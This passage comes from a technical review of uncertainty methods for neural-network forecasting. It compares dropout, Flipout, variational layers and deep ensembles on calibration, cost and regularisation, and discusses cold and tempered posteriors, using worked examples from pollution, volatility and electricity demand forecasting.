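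Both networks were combined with six methods: a second head for the noise with no random weights, dropout at a 20% rate, DropConnect at 5%, Bayes by Backprop, Flipout, and a deep ensemble of ten. Bayes by Backprop and Flipout used 50 passes per forecast. Each table cell gives the calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed coverage), then the NLL. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Pollution, feed-forward | Pollution, LSTM | Air pressure, feed-forward | Air pressure, LSTM |
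|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise head only | 0.21 / 5.57 | 0.28 / 8.04 | 0.18 / 2.62 | 0.29 / 6.70 |
| Dropout | 0.26 / 4.38 | 0.29 / 8.59 | 0.26 / 3.07 | 0.34 / 10.51 |
| DropConnect | 0.25 / 5.52 | 0.17 / 4.33 | 0.30 / 18.84 | 0.25 / 4.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.37 / 29.71 | 0.42 / 102.71 | 0.38 / 38.70 | 0.23 / 196.70 |
| Flipout | 0.35 / 17.84 | 0.34 / 13.85 | 0.40 / 36.16 | 0.43 / 96.60 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.20 / 1.86 | 0.17 / 1.61 | 0.18 / 1.32 | 0.17 / 1.56 |

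Dropout beat Flipout on both measures in all four settings, and the ensemble had the best NLL in each. The network with a noise head and no random weights was better calibrated than dropout in all four settings, although it does not model epistemic uncertainty.

Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro also forecast up to 12 hours ahead. Errors should grow with the horizon, but the intervals should widen to match, keeping calibration about the same. The researchers graded each method on how well it met these expectations. Dropout received "good" on air pressure with both networks, but "moderate" and "bad" on pollution. Flipout received "bad" in three of the four settings and "moderate" in the other.

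### Intervals without a noise term

Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro trained every network except the noise-head one with squared error, which doesn't train a network to estimate how noisy the outcomes are. Their standard deviations must therefore have come only from the spread between passes, which gives a means-only band. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, give this formula for their regression networks.

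If $\sigma$ is assumed to be the same at every hour, the published scores can be used to estimate roughly how narrow the bands were. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro's NLL omits the usual factor of one half, so for one forecast it is $\log\sigma^2 + (\hat y - y)^2/\sigma^2$. On pollution with the feed-forward network, Flipout's mean squared error of 0.43 and NLL of 17.84 imply a $\sigma$ of 0.14, or 21% of its root mean squared error. Dropout's mean squared error of 0.38 and NLL of 4.38 imply a $\sigma$ of 0.23, or 37% of its root mean squared error.

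The calibration errors provide an independent check. If errors are normal and the predicted standard deviation is a fraction $r$ of the true one, the average gap between stated and observed coverage over all levels is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r.$$

This gives 0.37 for Flipout and 0.27 for dropout, close to the reported 0.35 and 0.26. At these ratios, a 95% band contains about 33% of outcomes with Flipout and 53% with dropout. If each method's $\sigma$ had matched its typical error, the NLLs would have been 0.16 and 0.03, so differences in accuracy explain almost none of the gap between the methods.

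Dropout's better score is weak evidence that it estimates epistemic uncertainty better. The pollution record has more than 43,000 hours, so a network this small should have little epistemic uncertainty left on ordinary days. A method that estimated it correctly would score badly, because the intervals include no other source of uncertainty. Dropout scored better because its fixed 20% rate keeps predictions varying between passes no matter how much data there is.

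Flipout's spread may also have been smaller than it should be. The appendix lists the drop rates, the ensemble size and the number of passes, but no prior or KL weight for the variational layers. Valdenegro-Toro had disabled the prior in another comparison that year, and disabling it here too would make the spread collapse.

Training may also have been too short. Flipout and Bayes by Backprop have the same optimum, but with the LSTM on pollution their NLLs were 13.85 and 102.71, so at least one had not converged after 100 epochs. With the LSTM on air pressure, both forecast worse than always predicting the average would have.

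The LSTM results provide little evidence about recurrent Bayesian networks, because Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro kept the LSTM layers ordinary and put random weights only in the remaining dense layer. They said that no LSTM layer with uncertainty existed, but Gal and Ghahramani's dropout method, which uses a single mask per sequence, would have given them a dropout version.

### A random last layer for a volatility index

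Hortúa and Mora had the opposite problem because their intervals were too wide. They forecast the VIX, which measures the stock-market volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days. They used 2,500 daily values from August 2013 to July 2023 and tested on the last 250. They tried WaveNet, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer, all deep networks. WaveNet and the TCN apply filters to past values spaced increasingly far apart, and the transformer learns which past days to weigh most heavily.

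They gave the last layer of each network random weights in three ways. One was plain reparameterisation, with a single weight draw shared by the batch as in Bayes by Backprop. Another was Flipout. The third, multiplicative normalizing flows (MNF), draws weights from a richer distribution:

$$w_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i\,\mu_{ij},\,\sigma_{ij}^2).$$

Here $z_i$ is a random factor, with a learned distribution, shared by all the weights that leave unit $i$. The shared factor lets these weights vary together, which independent Gaussian weights cannot do.

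Hortúa and Mora then fitted one scaling factor $c$ for each network and method:

| Network | Plain reparameterisation | Flipout | MNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| TCN | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

They describe $c$ as multiplying the predicted uncertainty, but the equation they minimise applies it to the observed coverage:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(p - c\,\hat p(p))^2\big]},$$

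where $p$ is the stated level and $\hat p(p)$ the share of outcomes inside the interval. A factor below 1 therefore means that coverage was above the stated level. With $c = 0.74$, for example, a 50% interval would contain about 68% of outcomes. The factor is a compromise across levels, since the same division at the 90% level would give 122%. On either reading of $c$, all nine forecasters' intervals were too wide overall.

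MNF needed the least correction on all three networks. Flipout performed almost the same as plain reparameterisation on WaveNet, slightly better on the transformer and worse on the TCN. Both methods should reach the same solution, so these differences probably come from training noise.

The excess width has at least two possible causes. The training data include March 2020, when the index reached 82.7 against a ten-year average of 18, so the networks may have learned a noise level that was too high for the calmer test year. Giving the KL term too much weight would also widen the intervals, and Hortúa and Mora don't report the weight they used.

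Changing the prior had about as much effect as changing the method. With a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, the factor for MNF on the TCN rose from 0.88 to 0.98, but that version also used two hidden layers of 50 units, which may explain part of the improvement.

Hortúa and Mora also tried a range of conventional forecasting methods and were surprised to find that the best was the naive forecast, which assumes that the index will not change. Its typical error of 0.24 appears to be in index points, whereas the best network's error of 0.19 is in rescaled units of roughly 8 points each, so it equals about 1.5 points. The naive test may have covered only a few quiet days, so this doesn't prove that the naive forecast is better. It is still a good reason to check the point forecast against yesterday's value before choosing between these Bayesian layers.

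### Air quality in Trondheim

Murad, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) concluded in favour of Bayesian networks in *Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting*. They forecast levels of fine and coarse particles for the next 24 hours at four monitoring stations in Trondheim, Norway, using past readings, weather, traffic and street-cleaning reports. They trained on data from 2019 and tested on data from January 2020.

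Every network had a second output head to predict the noise, and every method with random weights used 1,000 forward passes. The variational network used Bayes by Backprop rather than Flipout, but both learn the same kind of weight distribution. Dropout was used at a 50% rate in a feed-forward network, an LSTM, and a graph network that links the stations. The table shows results averaged over the eight series, for intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes.

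| Method | Coverage | Average width (µg/m³) | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network | 93% | 19.8 | 0.49 | 1.29 |
| Dropout, feed-forward | 67% | 9.9 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| Dropout, LSTM | 72% | 12.7 | 0.56 | 2.64 |
| Dropout, graph network | 79% | 12.3 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 70% | 10.6 | 0.55 | 2.18 |

The variational network had a better CRPS and NLL than the feed-forward dropout network on all eight series. It also had the widest intervals, and Murad and colleagues point out a trade-off between narrow intervals and high coverage. They found that the variational network made the fewest confident mistakes but was also the least confident method.

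The variational network has better coverage mostly because its intervals are wider. If errors follow a bell curve, the feed-forward dropout intervals would need to be about 1.8 times as wide to match its 93% coverage. That would make them roughly 18 µg/m³ wide, close to the variational network's 19.8. The true factor is probably somewhat larger, because pollution errors occasionally spike. Scaling the dropout intervals by a factor fitted on validation data could have closed most of the coverage gap.

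The dropout network and the ensemble both fell far short of 95% despite their noise heads. This is probably because they had only one year of training data, which made their training errors, and therefore their noise estimates, too small. The variational network's noise estimate also absorbs the effect of its random weights, which would widen its intervals. The comparison therefore supports the variational network's total interval but doesn't show that the epistemic part is accurate. The single test month is also a narrow sample, because one spell of weather can affect all four stations at once.

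### Why the results conflict

Whether the network estimates noise matters most, because intervals that leave out noise score badly with either dropout or variational layers. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) took the 5th and 95th percentiles of 100 dropout passes through point forecasters, and coverage was far from the 90% target. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Monte Carlo Dropout for Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reports that its dropout intervals were the narrowest of those compared and contained only 11% of prices. It presents the narrowness as an advantage once calibration improves, but narrowness is not an advantage when coverage is this low. The two rival models covered 12% and 26%, so price spikes or the way the study built its intervals may have hurt all three.

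Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) show in *Torch-Uncertainty* how the ranking changes when both methods have a noise head. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two small datasets, Boston house prices and concrete strength. The dropout rate was 10%, the variational network was trained on the full ELBO, and both methods used ten passes.

| Method | Calibration error, houses | Calibration error, concrete | NLL, houses | NLL, concrete |
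|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise head only | 0.051 | 0.022 | −0.134 | 0.134 |
| Dropout | 0.079 | 0.048 | −0.074 | 0.251 |
| Variational network | 0.035 | 0.022 | −0.047 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.071 | 0.018 | −0.139 | 0.093 |

The variational network was better calibrated than dropout on both datasets, the reverse of Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro's result. Dropout had the better NLL on house prices. Neither dataset is a time series, so the table is evidence about the methods and not about forecasting in particular.

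Priors and training length also differ between studies. On a toy classification task, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich gave Flipout a mixture prior with standard deviations of 5 and 2 and trained it for 300 epochs, compared with 100 for the other methods. When they made the test inputs noisier, the uncertainty of Flipout and the ensemble rose, while that of dropout and DropConnect barely changed. Flipout looked much better here than in the 2022 comparison, but the tasks are so different that the prior and longer training can't explain the whole improvement.

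Researchers also put unequal effort into tuning the methods. Murad and colleagues chose a Laplace prior for their forecasting networks because it worked better than the alternatives, but they report the same 50% drop rate for every architecture. Dropout is sensitive to the drop rate, and *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) reports that dropout's intervals also depend on the architecture and the number of passes. Drop rates range from 10% to 50% in the comparisons described here, so dropout is hardly the same method in all of them.

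An operator can avoid most of these problems by running the comparison on local data. Every method should have the same noise head and the same number of tuning runs, and each should train until its validation score stops improving. A scaling factor fitted on validation data then removes differences in overall width. Any remaining difference in CRPS on later data shows whether one method better identifies which hours are uncertain. Repeating the test with three or more random starting points shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

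### Using both methods in one forecaster

Debnath and Mia combined the two methods in a transformer for electricity demand. They used dropout in the attention and feed-forward layers, made the feed-forward weights variational with a log-uniform prior, and added learned random noise to the attention scores. They raised the KL weight from zero to its full value over the first ten passes through the data. The network forecasts seven percentiles of demand directly instead of using a Gaussian noise head. A final step adjusts the percentiles using validation data.

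On day-ahead demand for PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, the model's CRPS was 7.4% better than a deep ensemble's. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes over the two test years. During heatwaves on the grids tested, coverage was 89.6%, compared with 64.7% for an ordinary LSTM, and during cold snaps it was 90.1%, compared with 67.2%.

This is strong performance where operators need it most, but it doesn't show which kind of random weight is responsible. The LSTM has no random weights, but it also differs from the transformer in architecture. Debnath and Mia removed components one at a time and found that noisy attention lowered the CRPS by 4.8% beyond what dropout and the variational layers achieved together.

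### What each method costs

The table compares costs for the small demand network with a noise head, which has 13,936 parameters.

| | Dropout | Flipout | Deep ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 13,936 | 27,872 | 69,680 |
| Training time, in ordinary runs | About 1 | 2 to 6 | 5 |
| Passes per forecast | 50 to 100 | 50 to 100 | 5 |
| Main settings to tune | Drop rates, weight decay | Prior, starting spread | Few beyond an ordinary network |

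Flipout's range assumes that each step takes twice as long. The upper end also assumes three times as many passes through the data, as in Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich's toy task. At that end, one Flipout run takes more compute time than training the whole ensemble, and the operator may need several runs to choose the prior. Murad and colleagues warn that Bayesian networks are sensitive to their settings, take longer to converge and are hard to use on large datasets.

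Forecasting time rarely determines which method to use for hourly demand. Debnath and Mia's transformer needed 1.84 seconds for 100 passes on a graphics processor and 0.42 seconds for 20, and using 20 passes instead of 100 changed coverage by less than 0.3 percentage points. Speed would matter more to an operator who forecasts thousands of substations every few minutes, and the ensemble's five passes are a real advantage in that case.

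### Choosing a method

For a small network, a deep ensemble with noise heads is the best starting point. Training five copies of such a network takes little compute, and ensembles had the best NLL in all four of Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro's settings and on both of Lafage and colleagues' datasets. Dropout is a poor match for small networks. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) warns that, in small or shallow networks, removing a fixed share of units weakens the forecast instead of calibrating its uncertainty. A 20% rate would leave about 51 of the demand network's 64 hidden units active on each pass.

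Dropout makes most sense for a large forecaster that takes days to train, particularly one that already uses dropout. It works with almost any architecture. Besher and colleagues list recent dropout forecasters built on LSTMs for road traffic, graph networks for traffic flow and convolutional networks for rainfall. The operator should tune the drop rate on later validation data and retune it when the record grows substantially.

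Flipout suits a moderately sized feed-forward network with limited data, when the operator has time to tune the prior. Its main advantage over fixed dropout is that its learned weight spreads can narrow as data accumulate, without anyone resetting a dropout rate. Plain reparameterisation is simpler and should do as well with batches of a few dozen windows. In a very large network, making only the last layer variational is a compromise that requires less computation.

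With many years of hourly training data, the choice between dropout and Flipout matters less on ordinary days. Chen and Yu found that, with all three of their methods, training on more wind-turbine records made the sampled networks agree more closely on mean power. As that disagreement shrinks, the noise head accounts for more of the prediction interval's width, so work on the noise head and calibration will usually improve the interval more than switching methods.

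The choice still matters in rare conditions such as a deep freeze, which favour the ensemble. Separately trained networks can fit the sparse records in different ways, whereas a dropout band may not widen in a gap in the data, and intervals from independent Gaussian weights tend to be too narrow there. But the ensemble's intervals in Trondheim contained only 70% of outcomes, so an operator who chooses an ensemble still has to correct their width on validation data.

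## How dropout and Bayesian layers regularise a network

Random weights change the point forecast as well as the interval, because the network also trains with them. Suppose a forecaster trains on squared error and draws new weights at every step. For one outcome $y$, the expected error over the weight distribution $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(y-f_w(x))^2\big] = \big(y-\mathbb{E}_q[f_w(x)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_q\big(f_w(x)\big).$$

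The first term is the squared error of the average forecast. The second is the spread between weight draws, which is the epistemic variance in the two-part formula. Training therefore pushes the epistemic estimate down at every training input, which gives some support to the idea that lowering epistemic uncertainty regularises the network. Whether it also limits overfitting depends on what has to change for the spread to fall.

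### Dropout shrinks the weights

In a linear forecaster, $\hat y = \sum_j w_j x_j$, the effect has an exact formula. With a drop rate of $d$, dropout leaves the average forecast unchanged, and each input adds a variance of $\frac{d}{1-d}w_j^2x_j^2$. Over $N$ records, the expected training loss is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\hat y_n)^2 + \frac{d}{1-d}\sum_j w_j^2\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_{nj}^2.$$

The penalty on each squared weight is scaled by the sum of its input's squared values. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) note in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that this is the same as applying ordinary weight decay after rescaling the inputs to equal size.

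The dropout penalty grows with every record, as the squared error does, so its shrinkage doesn't fade as data are added, whereas ordinary weight decay with a fixed coefficient has less and less effect. If the inputs are uncorrelated, dropout multiplies every least-squares weight by $1-d$, as it did in the one-weight network.

The table shows the difference for the earlier example of a working day between a public holiday and a weekend, where the true effect is 1 GW. It gives the expected squared error of the estimated effect in GW². The weight decay corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 1 GW, which happens to suit an effect of this size.

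| Such days on record | Plain average | Dropout at 10% | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

With two days of data, dropout removes some of the noise, but much less than weight decay does. With fifty days, dropout is slightly harmful because it still shrinks an estimate that no longer needs shrinking.

When inputs are correlated, dropout spreads the weight across them. Suppose yesterday's and last week's readings for 7 pm are identical, and the forecast needs a total weight of 1 on them. With a 10% drop rate and inputs of size 1, the penalty per record is 0.111 if one reading has all the weight and 0.056 if the two share it equally. Dropout also shrinks the total weight less when there are more similar inputs, by about 5% with two identical inputs and 0.5% with 24.

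For losses other than squared error, Wager and colleagues approximate dropout's penalty, and the approximation is accurate except for very confident predictions. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event, the penalty on a weight depends only on records where its input is active and the prediction is uncertain. This favours inputs that are rare but informative. They tested dropout on 75 training examples with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones. Where a useful input was active, dropout classified 73% of test cases correctly, compared with 66% for weight decay. Over all test cases, the figures were 55% and 53%. A forecaster that predicts whether tomorrow will set a demand record might benefit, but a linear forecaster trained on squared error does not gain this advantage.

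The same algebra applies to the last layer of the small demand network, where the inputs are the values of the 64 hidden units. Training can lower that penalty by shrinking the output weights, shrinking the hidden values or making several units do the same job. According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), researchers have shown that dropout in networks with one hidden layer amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty, which penalises the sum of a matrix's singular values and so favours matrices built from a few simple patterns.

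### Fixed noise does not shrink a linear model

A variational layer adds noise whose size does not depend on the weight's mean. In the linear forecaster, with weights $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, the expected error on one record is

$$\Big(y-\sum_j\mu_jx_j\Big)^2 + \sum_j\sigma_j^2x_j^2.$$

The second term does not contain $\mu_j$, so its gradient with respect to the mean weights is zero. Noise of a fixed size therefore makes training noisier but does not change the best mean weights. Flipout changes only how noisy the gradients are, so it does not change the best mean weights either.

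All the shrinkage comes from the KL term, which contains $\mu_j^2/(2s^2)$ for each weight, where $\mu_j$ is the weight's variational mean and $s$ is the prior's standard deviation. This penalty is weight decay. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear regression with known noise, the variational mean equals the exact posterior mean, whatever the spreads of the weights are. A linear variational forecaster therefore gives the same point forecast as one trained with ordinary weight decay of the right strength, and the learned spreads affect only the forecast interval.

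Wager and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input creates a penalty of $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$ per record, because the weights multiply the noise. Dropout also shrinks weights because they multiply the noise it adds.

### Nonlinear networks and sensitive weights

In a network with several layers, one layer's weights multiply the noise in another's. If the noise is small, the expected squared error is approximately

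$$(y-f_\mu(x))^2 + \sum_j\sigma_j^2\left(\frac{\partial f_\mu(x)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2,$$

where $f_\mu$ is the network with its mean weights. The added term penalises forecasts that change a lot when a weight changes a little. In the linear forecaster, that derivative is just the input $x_j$, which training cannot alter. In a deeper network it depends on the other weights, which training can alter.

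Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) prove in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* that this approximation holds for small noise if the network's second derivative with respect to each individual weight is zero, as with ReLU units, or if the model is flexible enough to fit its training data exactly. They use noise of a fixed size and no prior, which separates the effect of the noise from that of the KL term.

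Two weights in a row are enough to see it. Let the forecast be $abx$ with $x = 1$, and add independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to both $a$ and $b$. The expected squared error is

$$(y-ab)^2 + \sigma^2(a^2+b^2) + \sigma^4.$$

For a given product $c = ab$, the middle term is smallest when $a$ and $b$ have equal magnitude, where it equals $2\sigma^2|c|$. This is a lasso penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the effect. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the best product is 9.75 when outcomes average 10 and exactly zero when they average 0.2. Fixed noise in two layers thus removes small effects and subtracts a constant amount, here 0.25, from large ones, whereas dropout in a linear model removes a constant fraction. Orvieto and colleagues derive the matrix version for two-layer linear networks, which is again a nuclear-norm penalty.

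When the spreads are learned, this penalty fades as the number of records grows, because $\sigma^2$ falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number.

The $\sigma^4$ term is a problem in wide networks because every hidden unit adds one. In a version of the demand network with linear units, noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ on all the weights would add a variance of 1.1 to each standardised output, more than the variance of demand itself. With 640 hidden units instead of 64, it would add 11. Orvieto and colleagues avoid this by perturbing one layer at a time, and they report that small perturbations of this kind gave better test results than plain gradient descent on several kinds of network. Networks with variational layers usually perturb all those layers together. Dividing the prior variance by the number of inputs to each layer, as Foong and colleagues do, limits the sum of these terms to about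 1 at any width if the weights stay at the prior.

A speech experiment shows the noise and the prior working separately. Graves compared these versions of one recurrent network by the share of phonemes, or speech sounds, that each got wrong:

| Training method | Error |
|---|---|
| No regularisation except early stopping | 27.1% |
| Weight decay | 27.4% |
| Fixed weight noise, flat prior | 25.4% |
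| Fixed weight noise, Gaussian prior | 24.7% |
| Learned weight noise, Gaussian prior | 23.8% |

A flat prior provides no KL term to shrink the weights, yet noise with a flat prior beat weight decay, as expected from the sensitivity penalty. The noise only slowed overfitting, so that network still needed early stopping, unlike the two trained with noise and a Gaussian prior. Only one run is reported for each method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

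### The KL term as the cost of storing weights

An older way to understand the KL term treats training as data compression. To send a year of demand to a colleague who already has the inputs, you could send the network's weights and its errors, and the colleague could run the network and add the errors back. Better forecasts leave smaller errors, which take fewer digits to write down, but more precise weights take more digits. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed choosing the network that makes the whole message shortest.

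An efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a value of probability $p$. If the code for the errors assumes a bell curve, its length is a constant plus a term proportional to the squared error. If the code for the weights also assumes a bell curve and stores every weight to the same fine precision, its length is proportional to the squared weights, again plus a constant. Minimising the total length is then the same as training with weight decay. Hinton and van Camp regard this version as crude because it wastes bits on weights that could be stored less precisely without harming the forecast.

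Their alternative stores a random weight, and the net cost comes from a trick called bits-back coding:

1. Use a string of random bits to pick one precise value $w$ from the weight's learned distribution $q$.
2. Write down that value with a code based on the prior, which takes $-\log p(w)$.
3. The colleague decodes all the outcomes, repeats the training, and so recovers $q$ and the random bits that picked $w$. Those bits carried a message of length $-\log q(w)$ for free.

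Subtracting the recovered code length, $-\log q(w)$, from the code length of the weights under the prior, $-\log p(w)$, and averaging over $q$ gives the KL term, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w)]$. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing bits-back coding in 1990 and point out that it allows the variational loss to be interpreted as a code length.

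For a weight with mean 0.3, the earlier KL penalties of 1.85 at a spread of 0.1 and 4.15 at a spread of 0.01 equal 2.7 and 6.0 bits. Measuring the penalty in bits also shows how much information the weights can usefully hold. Suppose a forecaster cuts the standard deviation of the errors from 10 GW, the spread of demand over the year, to 1.2 GW. Each hourly reading then takes about 3.1 fewer bits to encode, which saves 26,800 bits over a year, or 2.2 bits for each of the demand network's 12,376 weights. If the weights use more than that on average, they take more bits than the forecasts save.

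Graves's best speech network used 0.53 bits per weight on average, so most of its 139,536 weights had stayed close to the prior. When he removed the 62% whose means were smallest relative to their spreads and retrained the rest, the error fell from 23.8% to 23.3%. He also argues that a network that compresses its training outcomes well must have found real patterns, so early stopping doesn't need a separate validation set. Skipping the validation set is riskier in demand forecasting, because patterns that compress last year's record can change next year.

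### The same fall in uncertainty from opposite causes

A short calculation shows why a low epistemic estimate says little about how strongly the network is regularised. In the one-weight network, outcomes average 10 and the noise variance is 25. With $n$ cases and a prior variance of $s^2$, the exact posterior variance $v$ and the estimate are

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{n}{25}+\frac{1}{s^2}, \qquad \text{estimate} = 10\left(1-\frac{v}{s^2}\right).$$

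| Cases | Prior variance | Estimate | Epistemic spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 9.98 | 0.10 |

Narrowing the prior halves the spread and moves the estimate from 8 to 2. Collecting 2,475 more cases reduces the spread much further and moves the estimate the other way, almost to the data average. Epistemic uncertainty falls in both cases, but the narrower prior reduces it through regularisation, while the extra cases reduce it by adding evidence, which also weakens regularisation.

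In the formula for the estimate, the prior removes a share $v/s^2$ of the data average, where $v$ is the posterior variance and $s^2$ is the prior variance. If the prior stays the same, lower epistemic uncertainty therefore always means less shrinkage. Strengthening the prior can reduce both epistemic uncertainty and overfitting, but the lower uncertainty does not cause the drop in overfitting.

Stronger shrinkage can still be right. With 25 cases, the narrow prior gives the lower expected squared error if the true average lies between −1 and 1. But the data average is 10 with a standard error of 1, so a true average in that range is extremely unlikely. The narrow prior's 95% band for the average runs from 1.1 to 2.9, which is narrower than the other prior's band for 25 cases but far more misleading.

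The split between noise and epistemic uncertainty also becomes less accurate if the network has to learn the noise, because the noise estimate absorbs the bias, as Jiménez and colleagues warn. In the case with the narrow prior, the errors around a forecast of 2 are large, so the variance head raises its noise estimate. This gives the data less weight relative to the prior, and the forecast falls again. The process settles at a forecast of about 0.5, with a noise variance of 115 instead of 25 and an epistemic variance of only 0.24. An operator would conclude that the series is very noisy and that the model has learned it well.

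### Over-regularisation

The KL term can constrain a network in a similar way, because a weight moves away from the prior only if the improvement in fit outweighs the increase in the KL term. In the demand network, each hidden unit has 168 input weights and 24 output weights. If each weight has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 under a standard normal prior, together they add about 356 to the KL term. Training can instead keep the 24 output weights near zero with standard deviations of 0.01, which adds about 99. The unit then has almost no effect on the forecast, so its input weights can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL term.

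The unit stays in use only if it raises the log-likelihood, summed over the training windows, by more than 257. That is 0.03 per window with a year of hourly data, but 0.36 with a single month. Switching off units that miss this threshold is useful automatic pruning when the record is short, but it causes underfitting when the prior is a poor match for the network and the units would have learned real patterns.

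The signs of over-regularisation are a training error about as high as the validation error, a large aleatoric estimate, and many weights whose spread is still close to the prior's. Weight decay can also over-regularise. When Graves let a network without weight noise learn the variance of its Gaussian prior, the variance shrank to about 0.003 and the phoneme error rose to 35.1%, far worse than with no penalty.

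Forecasters that cover many series can regularise only the part that overfits. *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting* (Butera, De Felice and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that share most of their weights across all the series and give each series its own short vector, called an embedding. On a road-traffic dataset, adding embeddings made the forecasts more accurate but also made the network more likely to overfit. Dropout on the embeddings alone fixed the overfitting, while regularising the whole network hurt accuracy. The shared weights need less regularisation because they learn from every series.

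### Cold and tempered posteriors

In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks often predicted better with an artificially sharpened posterior. Without sharpening, they could do worse than an ordinary network. This became known as the cold posterior effect. It was awkward because Bayes' rule should give the best average forecast if the model and the prior are right.

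Researchers sharpen the posterior in two ways. A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1. A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to the power $1/\tau$, which in variational training is equivalent to multiplying the KL term by $\tau$. Wen and colleagues divided the KL term by ten in their Flipout experiments, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.1$.

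The two have different effects on the one-weight example with 25 cases and a prior variance of 4:

| Posterior | Estimate | Epistemic spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 0.89 |
| Cold, $T = 0.01$ | 8 | 0.09 |
| Tempered, $\tau = 0.01$ | 9.98 | 0.10 |

Cooling multiplies the variance by $T$ and leaves the estimate unchanged, which Odgers and colleagues prove for linear regression in general. It can therefore correct an interval but not an over-regularised forecast. Tempering counts every record a hundred times, which gives the same result as having 2,500 cases. This reduces the prior's pull on the forecast, but it makes the spread too narrow because most of those cases were never observed.

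Researchers still disagree about why sharpening helps. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) review three possible causes: unsuitable priors on the weights, a likelihood that doesn't account for how people select, clean and augment image datasets, and the approximation to the posterior. To compare the effects of the prior and the approximation, they trained image classifiers without augmentation, using seven approximate methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$.

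The choice of method made a large difference, but the choice of prior family made little. Variational networks with independent Gaussian weights, including Bayes by Backprop, improved markedly at lower temperatures, while sets of separately represented networks, similar to deep ensembles, changed much less. The variational networks were the weakest overall, even at their best temperatures. Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's width fixed and tuned for accuracy, so they can't rule out that a better-scaled prior would help. They recommend tuning the temperature before trying other prior families, which is sensible for Flipout layers too.

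Odgers and colleagues offer a reason why independent weights should need cooling. Suppose two inputs are always equal, 100 records constrain only the sum of their weights, the noise variance is 25 and each weight has a prior variance of 1. In the exact posterior, one weight tends to rise as the other falls, so their sum has a variance of only 0.22. Independent weights cannot offset each other in this way. Each has a variance of 0.2, so the forecast has a variance of 0.4, almost twice the exact value. Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression with equal prior variances, independent weights overestimate the forecast's variance on average over the training inputs. The usual warning that variational methods underestimate uncertainty therefore holds for the individual weights but not, on average, for these forecasts.

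A demand forecaster fits this description closely, because neighbouring hours of the past week are strongly correlated. In the two-input example, a temperature of 0.56 would correct the interval for ordinary evenings. On an unfamiliar evening when the two inputs have opposite signs, the exact variance is 2, but the independent weights give only 0.4, and the same temperature lowers that to 0.22. The correction therefore makes the forecaster more overconfident in a deep freeze.

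*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong prior or likelihood makes sharpening useful only when the resulting Bayesian posterior underfits. It also shows that a sharpened posterior is the Bayesian posterior of a different model. In the one-weight example, tempering at 0.01 is the same as assuming that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 5. This justifies tempering as a form of model selection, but if a forecaster is trained with one noise level and reports intervals with another, the epistemic part can't be interpreted as it was before.

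### A load forecaster at temperature 0.01

In *Probabilistic electric load forecasting through Bayesian Mixture Density Networks*, Brusaferri, Matteucci and colleagues (2020) used a tempered posterior to forecast the electricity use of eight London households a day ahead. Their network had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, with standard normal priors and Flipout. Its inputs were the calendar and the load 24 and 48 hours earlier. Its output was a mixture of three bell curves, which can represent the skewed and spiky demand of a single home.

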